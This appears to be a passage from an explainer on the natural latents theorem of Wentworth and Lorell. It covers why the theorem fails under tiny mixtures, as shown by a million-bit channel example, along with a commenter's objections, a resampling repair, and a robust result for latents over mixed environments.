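Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their theorem isn't robust when the two agents' predictions agree only approximately. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives an example in which a channel receives a million random bits and outputs another million. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated to it. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, or less than one in a thousand trillion.

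The entire input is a natural latent for the agent who expects a copy, and a constant is one for the agent who expects noise, each with an error of less than a billionth of a bit. The agents' latents therefore differ by a million bits, although the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction. So a divergence that is small compared with the size of the system does not guarantee similar latents.

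Fifty bits is a large disagreement by another standard, since moving from one theory to the other takes evidence as strong as 50 heads in a row from a coin believed to be fair. One commenter doubts that the result is undesirable, because a short report of a decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists divide up a whole field, and also doubts that networks and people trained on ordinary data disagree in this way. For examples built like this one, latents that differ by n bits and have errors of at most ε require a divergence of roughly log₂(n/ε) bits. With n = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is nearly 7 bits. This example therefore doesn't apply to two networks whose predictions diverge by a small fraction of a bit, although other kinds of example might.

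The post's partial repair is for each agent to build a latent by redrawing every part at random, given the values of the others. In the channel example, the two agents then agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the channel. The post also proves a general limit on such disagreement, but it weakens as the number of parts grows. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* shows that if a latent over a mixture of several environments stays approximately natural when the mixture's proportions change, it is also approximately natural within each environment.

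An experimenter can apply this result by repeating steps 2 and 3 with different proportions of each condition, such as clear days, fog and nights when one camera fails. A variable that passes only under the original proportions may depend on how often each condition occurred in the training data. Two networks trained on different proportions could then represent it differently, even if both had learned their own data perfectly.
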